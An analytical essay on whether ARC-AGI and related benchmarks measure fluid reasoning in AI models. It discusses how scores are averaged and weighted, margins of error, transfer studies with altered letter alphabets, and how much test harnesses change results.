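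Mondorf and colleagues looked inside one model, Qwen3.5-27B, and measured how similar its internal states were after it had read the examples for different tasks. Tasks that call for the same kind of action, such as recolouring or moving objects, tended to produce similar states, even when their rules and scenes differed. At the layer where this was clearest, a task's state was closer to that of a task with the same action than to that of a task with a different action 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. When the researchers compared only tasks that looked alike, the figure was still 72%. This suggests that the model represents something more abstract than the appearance of the grids. But they point out that it doesn't show the model uses this information to solve the tasks. To test that, someone would have to alter the internal states and see whether the answers changed accordingly.

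The most direct evidence that a system has a general method would be success on quite different reasoning problems without further training. A language model might do well on them by a process unlike people's, but TRM would need new training before it could attempt any.

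## How much of fluid reasoning do the tasks cover?

The ARC tests and Raven's matrices mostly test whether the solver can discover a rule from examples, which is one of the three kinds of reasoning that psychologists group under fluid reasoning. They test much less of the other two, which are working out what follows from stated facts and reasoning about numbers. A test can therefore measure rule discovery very well and still leave out much of fluid reasoning.

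### Three narrow abilities

Most major intelligence tests now follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which combines Cattell and Horn's theory with later work by John Carroll. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes it, the model has three levels. General intelligence is at the top. Below it are broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning, visual processing and short-term memory, and at the bottom are more than 80 narrow abilities. Three of these belong to fluid reasoning:

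- *Induction* is finding the rule behind a set of cases.
- *General sequential reasoning* is working out, step by step, what follows from stated premises. It is mostly deduction.
- *Quantitative reasoning* is reasoning about numbers and how they relate, as in a number series or Horn's shoe puzzle.

Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of deduction. Last night Mark either went to the gym or visited his teacher. If he drove, he didn't go to the gym. He would visit his teacher only if they had an appointment, and they had none. So he didn't visit his teacher, which means he went to the gym and therefore didn't drive. This problem states all the rules the solver needs, whereas solving an ARC puzzle is mostly a matter of finding the rule.

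Hendrycks and colleagues link both Raven's and the original ARC to induction. The other entries in the table are estimates based on what a solver has to do.

| Test | Induction | Deductive or sequential reasoning | Quantitative reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | High: find the rules behind the drawings | Some: combine the rules and eliminate options | Low: some rules involve number or size |
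| ARC-AGI-1 | High: find the rule behind the example grids | Some: apply the rule to a new grid | Low: count cells or compare sizes |
| ARC-AGI-2 | High: find a rule that often has several steps | Moderate: carry out the steps in order | Low: count cells or compare sizes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | High: work out the controls and the goal | Moderate: plan a series of moves | Low: depends on the game |

Suppose the three narrow abilities count equally, and a system scores 85% on a perfect test of induction. Its average across all three could be as low as 28%, if it fails everything else, or as high as 95%, if it gets everything else right. If a test covers a fraction *w* of an ability and the system scores *s* on it, the overall score lies between

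*w* · *s* and *w* · *s* + (1 − *w*).

Thousands of extra induction puzzles would make the 85% more precise, but they wouldn't narrow this range.

Gaps in coverage matter less when people take the test. Someone who is good at one kind of reasoning is usually fairly good at the others, so psychologists can estimate the untested kinds from the tested ones. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this pattern doesn't necessarily hold for AI systems. For example, TRM, the tiny network trained on grid puzzles, couldn't take the problem about Mark as input.

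### What ARC leaves out on purpose

ARC's designers have good reasons for leaving out language and learned knowledge. A reasoning problem in words also tests reading, and a problem about contracts or chemistry favours people who have studied those subjects. People might then get it wrong because they lack the knowledge, or get it right from memory. The *ARCANA* task based on Kepler's second law had this flaw. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* claims that the games in ARC-AGI-3 "isolate abstract reasoning".

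As a result, the tests miss reasoning that draws on knowledge. For example, a mechanic who hears an unfamiliar noise may never have seen the fault before, but works it out from what they know about engines. ARC puzzles contain no novel problems of this kind.

The leading models of early 2026 scored below 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games while people were using the models for programming and research. ARC Prize describes the benchmark as the "lowest common denominator" of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, and says real-world tasks make the same demands. If so, a system that fails the games should also struggle with a lot of real work. ARC Prize could reply that training had already made programming and research familiar to the models. This is plausible, but it also means that many real tasks don't require much of what the games test.

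Leaving out language can make a system look worse or better than it would on a broader test. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for deduction, which they test in words, but only half marks for induction. GPT-5 would probably have scored higher on a test with more verbal deduction, while TRM would have failed it.

### General claims from particular datasets

In 2021 Raji and colleagues criticised claims of general ability that rest on particular datasets. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes their definition of a benchmark as data and a metric "conceptualized as representing one or more specific tasks or sets of abilities". The word "conceptualized" matters because somebody has to decide that a collection of coloured grids represents fluid reasoning, and that decision needs support.

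Branford and Kraft add that datasets are likely to reflect the priorities of the people who make them. They cite Kraft, Simon and Schimmler's analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, which found that several had a disproportionate number of questions about men or Western places. ARC's grids avoid that bias, but they still reflect the designers' view of which ideas count as core knowledge.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, studied how well benchmark makers support such decisions. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522. A team of 29 experts then chose 445 articles that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. For each benchmark, they recorded what it was meant to measure,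 how its makers chose and scored the tasks, and what they claimed from the results. When two people reviewed the same article, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), so the percentages are approximate.

About 22% of the benchmarks had no definition of what they measured. Of those with a definition, 48% used a contested one, meaning that the concept has many possible definitions or no clear one. Together, these two groups make up about 59% of all the benchmarks. Bean and colleagues later describe the 48% as a share of all benchmarks, which could raise the total to about 70%.

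A contested definition can still be a good one, but it makes coverage harder to judge. ARC-AGI-3 may cover a fair part of intelligence as Chollet defines it, at least for games, but it covers much less of fluid reasoning as the CHC model divides it.

Bean and colleagues treat the tasks in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. Only 17% of the benchmarks used any random sampling from a defined set, and 7% used only that method. Another 12% relied entirely on material that was easy to get, and 27% relied on it partly. Their example is AIME, a maths exam taken without calculators. It uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it does with larger numbers.

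They recommend that benchmark makers define the ability precisely, state which aspects they exclude, and measure its parts separately. They also recommend random sampling or stratified sampling, in which the tester sorts the possible tasks into groups and draws some from each. For fluid reasoning, the groups could be the three narrow abilities, each with its own score.

Nobody has a list of all novel problems, and the problems on a published list wouldn't stay novel for long. These are good reasons not to demand a truly random sample from ARC, but they don't explain why a test of fluid reasoning should have no number series or verbal deduction.

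Knowledge is one explanation, but where a benchmark requires knowledge it isn't meant to measure, Bean and colleagues suggest testing the models on that knowledge first and adjusting the scores. Testers could then set reasoning problems in words, but they would need to identify all the relevant knowledge, including worked solutions to similar problems that a model may have learned in training. ARC's approach depends less on prior knowledge, but its tasks cover less of fluid reasoning.

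### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* covers far more than the ARC tests do. Hendrycks and colleagues took its ten abilities from the CHC model and left out physical ones such as movement and touch.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
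| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models, with the same totals. The 57% is therefore the score of a model from August 2025, not of the leading models of late 2026.

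One advantage of this approach is that psychologists drew up the list of abilities before anyone argued about AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system therefore can't pass by excelling on a favourable subset. It also notes that this kind of breadth means covering different areas, not coping with new conditions within an area.

On-the-spot reasoning doesn't quite match fluid reasoning in the CHC model. Induction is worth four points and deduction two. The other four are for theory of mind (working out what other people believe), planning, and adaptation. Quantitative reasoning has no points of its own under on-the-spot reasoning, although mathematics is a separate ability. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and one on adaptation. The adaptation test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the solver sorts cards by a hidden rule, learns only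 whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes.

The seven points also don't mean that GPT-5 had 70% of a typical person's reasoning, because of how the scoring works. Hendrycks and colleagues test induction with Raven's matrices, once in words and once as images. In each format, a result below the 50th percentile of people gets no points, one from the 50th up to the 90th gets one point, and anything higher gets two. Someone at the 50th percentile in both formats would therefore get two of the four points, the same as GPT-5, and someone slightly below it in both would get none.

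GPT-4 scored zero for reasoning because it didn't reach the thresholds for earning points, but it solved a quarter of the ConceptARC tasks, so it could evidently find some rules. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the test, rather than anyone with a college degree. Many well-educated adults would presumably score less.

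### How weights and averages drive the total

If a system scores 100% on five abilities and 0% on the other five, its arithmetic mean is 50%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0%, because a single zero makes the product zero. A system that scores 50% on all ten abilities gets 50% by both methods. The arithmetic mean is appropriate if strengths can make up for weaknesses, and the geometric mean if every ability is indispensable, but the test results can't show which is true.

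Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean makes uneven systems look too general. A system with no long-term memory, for example, can't fully make up for it with excellent mathematics. Fourati uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

AGI(*p*) = ( (*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n* )^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores on the *n* abilities. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, and lower values punish weaknesses even more. Fourati's own measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%, compared with arithmetic means of 27% and 58%. (The 58% is a point higher than the total that Hendrycks and colleagues now publish.)

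Within on-the-spot reasoning, the averaging method makes an even bigger difference. GPT-5's 70% falls to 19% with a weighted geometric mean and to about 5% with an unweighted one, because GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation. A single zero would strictly make both geometric means zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks.

With that tiny number, GPT-5's geometric mean across all ten abilities is 16%, but the result depends heavily on the number chosen. Replacing the zero for memory storage with 1% of full marks would have given about 39%, and a trillionth of full marks would have given about 4%. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% and 18% in two versions. This is weak support, since an easier or harder set of puzzles would have favoured a different average. Fourati's criticism of the arithmetic mean is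 more convincing than the proposed replacement.

The total score also depends on how the abilities are weighted. GPT-5 would score 32% if memory storage counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, but 63% if reasoning counted for half instead. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes another index based on the CHC model, one that gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability. On that index, a system with perfect marks in quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning but no sensory or motor ability would score 50%.

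Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally because they want to reward breadth and don't know how important each ability is in AI systems. They accept that other weights could be reasonable and that the total "could be misleading", for example when a system scores 90% overall but can't store new memories. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile as well as the total, which would answer much of Fourati's criticism. But they also use the totals to measure how far AI systems are from AGI, and a total that changes this much with the weights isn't suited to that.

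In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) calls the framework a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but objects that it treats intelligence as a flat checklist. A system that scores 90% on speed gets nine points towards AGI even if it can't retain anything from one session to the next.

The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* objects to how the framework decides what belongs to the system. Hendrycks and colleagues disable external tools such as internet search when they test long-term memory, because they regard such tools as workarounds for a weakness. The post asks why a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes out before answering, isn't also a workaround. There is a reasonable case for the ban, since a person who looks up an answer hasn't shown that they remember it. But the post is right that the framework needs a clear rule for which aids are part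 of the system, especially if AI systems are eventually built from several separate parts.

### Generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose to measure generality and stop trying to measure intelligence. They argue that tests such as ARC and Raven's usually involve up to three assumptions. *Generality* means that a system should do well on a wide range of tasks. *Stability* means that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters. *Realism* means that intelligence is a real property that explains the results. Dhar and colleagues think evaluation needs only generality, which they define as

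generality of *M* = average of *f*(*M*, *t*) over tasks *t* drawn from *Q*

where *f* is how well model *M* does on a task and *Q* is the range of tasks, including how often each occurs. They support this partly by showing that models with higher ARC scores don't always do better on LMArena, which measures which answers people prefer.

They also imagine three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot for all three sports and succeeds. The second trains only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first engineer knew that polo was coming and the second didn't prepare for it. A fairer test would have all three robots play a fourth sport that none of the engineers had expected.

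Since an average can hide which tasks a model fails, Dhar and colleagues add a second measure, which is higher when a model's successes are concentrated in a narrow range of difficulty. Under their formula, taken literally, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder would score about 32 times as high as one that solves every task up to difficulty 10. The measure could still help describe how predictable a model is, but it would need to appear beside a measure of how much the model can do.

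The more serious problem is the choice of *Q*. Dhar and colleagues ask for a "diverse and representative sample of tasks", but it isn't clear what the sample should represent. Suppose a model scores 90% on verbal questions and 20% on grid puzzles. Its generality is 76% if four fifths of the tasks are verbal questions, but 34% if four fifths are grid puzzles. The choice of tasks therefore has the same effect as the choice of weights in *A Definition of AGI*.

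Dhar and colleagues could answer that *Q* should depend on the purpose. A company that wants a model for customer emails can sample its own emails without needing a theory of intelligence. This is a good answer for the company. They also argue mathematically that testing on *n* tasks instead of one reduces the limit on the gap between measured and future performance by a factor of about √*n*, so with 25 tasks the limit would be about a fifth as large. But the argument applies only to future tasks from the same *Q*.

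Fluid reasoning is supposed to help people with problems unlike those they have met before, and nobody knows how common each kind of unfamiliar problem will be. We can expect a system to solve such problems only if we have reason to think its performance on the tested tasks will carry over. An underlying ability would give us that reason, which is why psychologists look for one instead of just averaging people's scores on many tasks.

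## Does success on a fixed test set carry over to new tasks?

A benchmark score might hold for new tasks of the same family, such as fresh ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and might also hold for other kinds of tasks, such as number series or games. Sampling theory gives a margin of error for the fresh puzzles but not for number series or games, so performance on those has to be tested directly.

### The margin of error on 120 tasks

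Suppose a system solves 102 of 120 tasks, or 85%. If the tasks are a random sample from the family, the standard error of the score is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 120) ≈ 3.3 percentage points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured score, from about 79% to 91%. If testers drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the system's score on the whole family. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many tasks.

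The formula fails for a perfect score, where it gives an error of zero. A system that would fail 2.5% of the task family still has about a 5% chance of solving 120 tasks without a mistake.

Comparing two systems requires their results on each task as well as their totals. Suppose a second system solves 108 of the same tasks, or 90%. If it solved every task the first system solved plus six more, a result that one-sided would occur only about 3% of the time between two equally good systems. If it solved 12 tasks the first system missed but missed six the first system solved, a split at least that uneven would occur about 24% of the time. Reynolds makes a similar point with data from an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, the average score moved by less than one point, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average.

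ARC's tasks aren't a random sample, since people wrote them and the Foundation dropped those that too few testers could solve. Some tasks may also test the same idea. If the 120 tasks came in 30 groups of four, with the tasks in each group sharing an idea, and a system's results within a group correlated at 0.5, they would carry only as much information as 48 independent tasks. The interval would then run from about 75% to 95%.

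The interval also applies only to the family of tasks that testers sampled. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private, and according to *ARC-AGI-3* it deliberately gave the private games different mechanics. A precise score on the public games therefore doesn't estimate the score on the private ones.

### Green emeralds and grue ones

Goodman's riddle explains why more puzzles of the same kind don't help with the games or the number series. Every emerald examined so far is green, so we expect the next one to be green. Goodman calls a thing *grue* if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before that date and is blue. Until that date, every emerald examined is both green and grue. But anyone who predicts that all emeralds are grue has to expect the first one examined after it to be blue.

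Reynolds applies this to benchmarks with an example from law. A model's correct answers may fit "general legal reasoning", "answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied" and "recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources". These descriptions lead to the same predictions for every question in the test, but to different ones for a request that requires the model to search for current law.

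A system might reason fluidly, or it might be able to work out unfamiliar rules in coloured grids but not elsewhere. Every correct answer on ARC-AGI-2 fits both possibilities equally well.

Nobody seriously expects blue emeralds, but at least one gridwise system exists. It is TRM, the tiny network that needs new training for every puzzle. Goodman's reason for preferring "green" to "grue" was that people have used "green" successfully in many past predictions, which he called entrenchment, and have no such history with "grue". That reasoning gives less support to "fluid reasoning" as a description of machines. The term has a good record of predictions about people, whose scores on matrices go with their scores on other reasoning tests, but its record for machines is short, and it would have led to false predictions about TRM.

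Besides relying on entrenchment, Reynolds asks evaluators to state exactly which new cases their claim covers, list the differences that could plausibly defeat it, and deliberately vary those differences.

### When supported inferences don't join up

If an evaluator does this for one inference and someone else does it for the next, the two inferences may still not form a supported chain, according to Reynolds's principle. His examples show two ways this can happen.

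Sometimes separate findings can't be combined to support a broader conclusion. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant text, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in another application's drafts. These findings don't show that memos from that application will be sound after a lawyer's review. The application might overlook an important case on a fifth of requests without inventing anything, and those memos would be defective even though both findings were true.

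Even when findings concern the same drafts, combining them can give a wrong prediction. To put numbers on one of Reynolds's examples, suppose lawyers review 100 drafts from each of two systems. The system with the higher benchmark score produces ten faulty drafts, of which eight leave out a case and two invent one. The other system produces 40 faulty drafts, all with invented cases. The lawyers catch every invention and no omissions, so they catch 42 of the 50 faulty drafts, or 84%. If we applied that rate to the higher-scoring system, we would expect fewer than two of its faulty drafts to get through. But all eight drafts with omissions get through, compared with none from the other system.

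Reynolds proposes an audit that describes the evidence and the conclusion of an inference using the same five fields. The table shows this audit for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that ARC Prize tested in July 2026.

| Field | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | GPT-5.6 Sol answering a puzzle | GPT-5.6 Sol playing turn by turn |
| Cases | Grid puzzles with worked examples | Games without instructions |
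| Conditions | Two attempts per puzzle | Up to five times the human median number of actions per level |
| Outcome | Share of puzzles solved | Squared efficiency compared with people |
| Period | July 2026 | July 2026 |

The model's name and the date are the same for both tests, and almost everything else is different. Both tests aim to measure fluid intelligence, but that doesn't make up for these differences. If the second score is much lower, any of the differences could be the cause.

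### o3 on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

OpenAI's o3 is a simpler case because ARC-AGI-2 kept the format and scoring of ARC-AGI-1. However, o3 had two versions, and people often mix up their scores.

In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview version of o3, which OpenAI had trained partly on ARC's public training tasks. It scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with roughly 170 times as much computation. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, tuned for use in products. At its medium setting it scored about 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize estimated from partial testing that the cheaper preview set-up would score about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Because the preview's 87.5% and the released model's 3% come from different models, the gap between them doesn't measure how far either model's score falls from one test to the other.

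The released model still fell by 50 points. Harder puzzles might account for the whole drop. If an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle were like five or six ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a row, and the model had a 53% chance at each, it would solve about 0.53^5.5, or 3%, of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Its score would be lower because each puzzle gave it more chances to make a mistake, even though its ability to transfer was intact.

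The same calculation doesn't work for the preview. With a 75.7% chance of getting each step right, it should have solved about 22% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, not 4%. Much of its lead over the released model on ARC-AGI-1 may have been specific to that test, perhaps because it had practiced on the training tasks. This is weak evidence, since the step-by-step model is crude and the 4% is only an estimate, but difficulty explains this part of the comparison least well.

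The Foundation's choice of tests also affects the size of the gap. The Foundation says the ARC series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, and it makes new versions as AI advances. A test that leading models already passed would be useless for that purpose, so a new ARC test will almost always begin with low scores, however general the models are.

### GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

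Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of the gap may come from ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule, which squares the ratio of human actions to Sol's. Sol could have scored 7.8% by finishing every level with about 3.6 times as many actions as the human baseline, or by matching the baseline in about four of the 55 semi-private games and completing no levels in the rest. Without the squaring, it would score about 28% in the first case but still about 8% in the second. Working out how much of the gap comes from scoring therefore requires the completion rates.

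Difficulty may also explain part of the drop from 92.5% to 7.8%. People completed only 42% of their plays even on the easier public games, so they might also have done worse on the harder ones.

The third difference is the format. The Foundation argues that models can read the games well enough, citing a variant of one game on which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% when researchers ran it with specially written software. This suggests the model could read at least that game, though on another it scored 0.0% with and without the software. But the new format also requires models to explore without examples and keep track of many turns, which are among the skills the new test is meant to measure. It may therefore not be possible to cleanly separate an obstacle created by the format from a genuine failure to transfer.

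Comparing models with one another avoids some of these difficulties. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, two points below Sol, but 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, almost four times Sol's score. Both models faced the same kind of games and the same scoring rule. The two-point gap on ARC-AGI-2's 120 puzzles could easily be chance, but the 22-point gap on ARC-AGI-3 is hard to explain that way even with only 55 games, because the standard errors could be no more than about four points for Sol and six for Opus 5. The models evidently differ in some way that affects how they play games but did not show up in their ARC-AGI-2 scores. Both scores were close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference to appear.

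### Letter strings in unfamiliar alphabets

A cleaner way to test transfer is to change one feature of a task, keep the rule, and give both versions to people as well as AI models. Researchers have done this with letter-string puzzles, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised to study analogy. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m.

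In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022; journal version 2023), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave such problems to OpenAI's GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates. The problems used six kinds of change, such as sorting the letters or removing a repeated one. Harder problems had as many as three complications, such as reversing the order or using numbers in place of letters. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most kinds of problem, and did well on a new set of number puzzles modelled on Raven's matrices. Webb and colleagues concluded that it had acquired the ability to reason by analogy without training on the tasks.

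A sceptic could reply that the alphabet is everywhere in a model's training text. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues describe how to test whether a model relies on such familiarity by changing a task's usual assumptions but keeping the reasoning the same. A model with a general procedure should do about as well as before, while one with a procedure tailored to the usual version should do worse. When Hodel and West did this in *Response* (2023), using an invented alphabet and steps of two letters instead of one, GPT-3's accuracy fell.

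In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger study with 263 people and three GPT models. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced it with a list of symbols. Each problem showed the new order. For example, if b and u are swapped, the letter after t is b, so replacing the last letter of q r s t with the next one gives q r s b.

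On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 got 49% and GPT-4 got 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse when the alphabet changed, especially with symbols. This difference largely disappeared on problems with three complications, where people got only 26% right and GPT-4 20%, because scores that low had little room to fall.

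Lewis and Mitchell also altered the number puzzles. Replacing the digits with symbols had almost no effect on accuracy. But when they moved the empty cell from the bottom right corner to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. A reader who saw only the original scores would have wrongly expected GPT-4 to beat people on the version with the moved cell too.

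Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued in reply, in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, that an altered alphabet adds a counting problem, which language models are known to be bad at. One of their alphabets contains the stretch q a h v g m u, and in one problem q a h v changes to q a h m. The solver has to find v and m in the list and notice that they are two places apart before inferring the rule.

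They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to look up the positions of letters. In the journal version (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025), GPT-4's accuracy was 21.7% without code and 22.5% when it could run code but they told it not to. When it used code, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from 196 people's. When asked directly how far apart two letters were, GPT-4 without code was right only 10.8% of the time.

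The preprint lists 50 errors in 120 problems for GPT-4 with code, a score of about 58%, plus or minus nine points. A sample that small could hide a moderate difference between GPT-4 and people. But GPT-4 failed nine of the ten problems that required extending a sequence by a step of two, and in those nine it hadn't used code to measure the step, which strongly supports the counting explanation.

Lewis and Mitchell checked that their models could usually name the next or previous letter in a new alphabet, which seems to be evidence against this explanation. But naming the next letter is easier than measuring the distance between two letters, which a solver needs to do to find the rule, so both findings could be right. Trouble with counting doesn't explain the results on the number puzzles, though. GPT-4 correctly located the empty cell in all nine positions, but its accuracy still dropped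 when the cell moved.

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) also tested children aged seven to nine. All participants worked on the same five types of problem in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols.

| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
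| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude-3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

All four models scored about as well as the children or better with the Latin alphabet, but worse than them with symbols. Claude could find the letters one or two places before or after a given letter about equally well in all three alphabets, so difficulty with the order of the letters doesn't seem to explain its drop in score. But this check didn't test whether Claude could tell how far apart two letters were. The researchers also limited the models to ten tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, which left no room to work through a problem.

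The answer to the dispute depends partly on whether the system being judged includes the use of code. GPT-4 could do the task in a new alphabet when it used code, but mostly failed without it. Webb and colleagues point out that the model itself rewrote the problem as one about numbers, and that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones. This is a fair defence of GPT-4 with code, but the original claim still fails as a prediction, because the success of GPT-3 and GPT-4 on ordinary letter strings did not indicate that they would need help with shuffled ones.

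The dispute also concerns old models. Nobody seems to have published altered-alphabet results for the leading models of 2025 and 2026, and *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still relies on Lewis and Mitchell's figures for GPT models. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests two small open models on letter strings. After two examples, the models mostly succeeded at moving the last letter forward but had more trouble moving the first letter back. These strings used the normal alphabet, so the results provide little evidence about transfer.

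Newer models have been tested on similarly altered grid puzzles. GPT-5.2 lost about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 when Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols, but it still solved more than 60% of the tasks. On the new analogy tasks in *ARCANA*, it scored between 37% and 51%, depending on the prompt and the treatment of typing errors, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 6% and 9%. The average person solved about 69% of these tasks. The models ran at their default reasoning settings, which may have lowered some of their scores. Much of GPT-5.2's ability seems to carry over to unfamiliar grid tasks, though less than its best results elsewhere might suggest.

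### More general models, or models adapted to each test?

Each of the ARC gaps has shrunk quickly. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from o3's 3% in April 2025 to Sol's 92.5% in July 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra passed 60% in September. Anyone who took the early failures as proof that the models couldn't transfer their skills has to explain these gains.

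One explanation is that the models are becoming more general and can do more kinds of unfamiliar task each year. Another is that developers adapt their models to each test once it is public, for instance by training on generated puzzles, and that little of the improvement carries over to other tasks. Scores would rise after a test comes out in either case, so the rise doesn't show which explanation is right. Low scores at release don't show this either, because the Foundation looks for tasks that current models can't do.

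The rise on ARC-AGI-3 is probably better evidence of generality than the rise on ARC-AGI-2. Developers have only 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games to imitate, and the private ones differ from them by design, whereas the Foundation itself believes that leading models had dense practice on ARC-AGI-2. Sol, however, shows that a model can get close to the top of ARC-AGI-2 and gain little on ARC-AGI-3 from whatever got it there. I guess that the gains reflect both generality and practice, but the published scores can't be used to work out how much each contributed.

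To find out whether gains on ARC-AGI-3 carry over to new games, researchers could write a second set now, check that people find it about as hard, and publish nothing about it. They would have to choose the games without looking at how models do, or they would build in low scores again. They could then test models from before and after the release of ARC-AGI-3 on both sets. Suppose an early model scores 1% on each, and a later one scores 60% on ARC-AGI-3. If the later model also scores around 55% on the sealed games, its improvement is mostly general, at least across games. If it scores 5% on them, most of the improvement is specific to ARC-AGI-3 and games like it.

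A similar experiment could measure how much practice a model needs. Testers would give successive models a few tasks from a new family, then a few dozen, then a few hundred, and record how many each model needs to reach a fixed score. A more general model should need fewer than its predecessors, while one that developers had merely adapted to earlier tests should need about as many.

Either experiment could be run only a few times with the same tasks, since testing a model through a developer's servers risks leaking them. Sealed games would show transfer to other games, but to support a claim about fluid reasoning, the sealed set would also need number series and verbal deduction, and people would need to attempt the same problems.

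## How much does the score depend on how the test is run?

A model's score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that handles the model's memory, its tools and its exchanges with the task during a test. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games with two harnesses, and its best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

A score therefore measures a model together with its harness, its instructions and the amount of reasoning it may do. *ARC-AGI-3* reports an extreme case, in which the Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that people made, with no contribution from the model.

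### What a model remembers between moves

On each turn of ARC-AGI-3, a model can reason in private before sending a reply that contains one action. Suppose that on turn 12 it works out that a door stays open only while a block rests on a switch. The Standard harness drops the private reasoning before turn 13 but carries replies forward as notes, so the model still has the discovery only if it wrote it in its reply. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning available on later turns.

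The harnesses also handle long games differently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the official harness of July, which dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 42 frames at one character per cell. The Provider Adapter uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary.

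OpenAI trains its models to work with both settings and uses them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. When OpenAI turned both on for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning

ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for reasoning effort with each harness. The table rounds the costs to the nearest $100.

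| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
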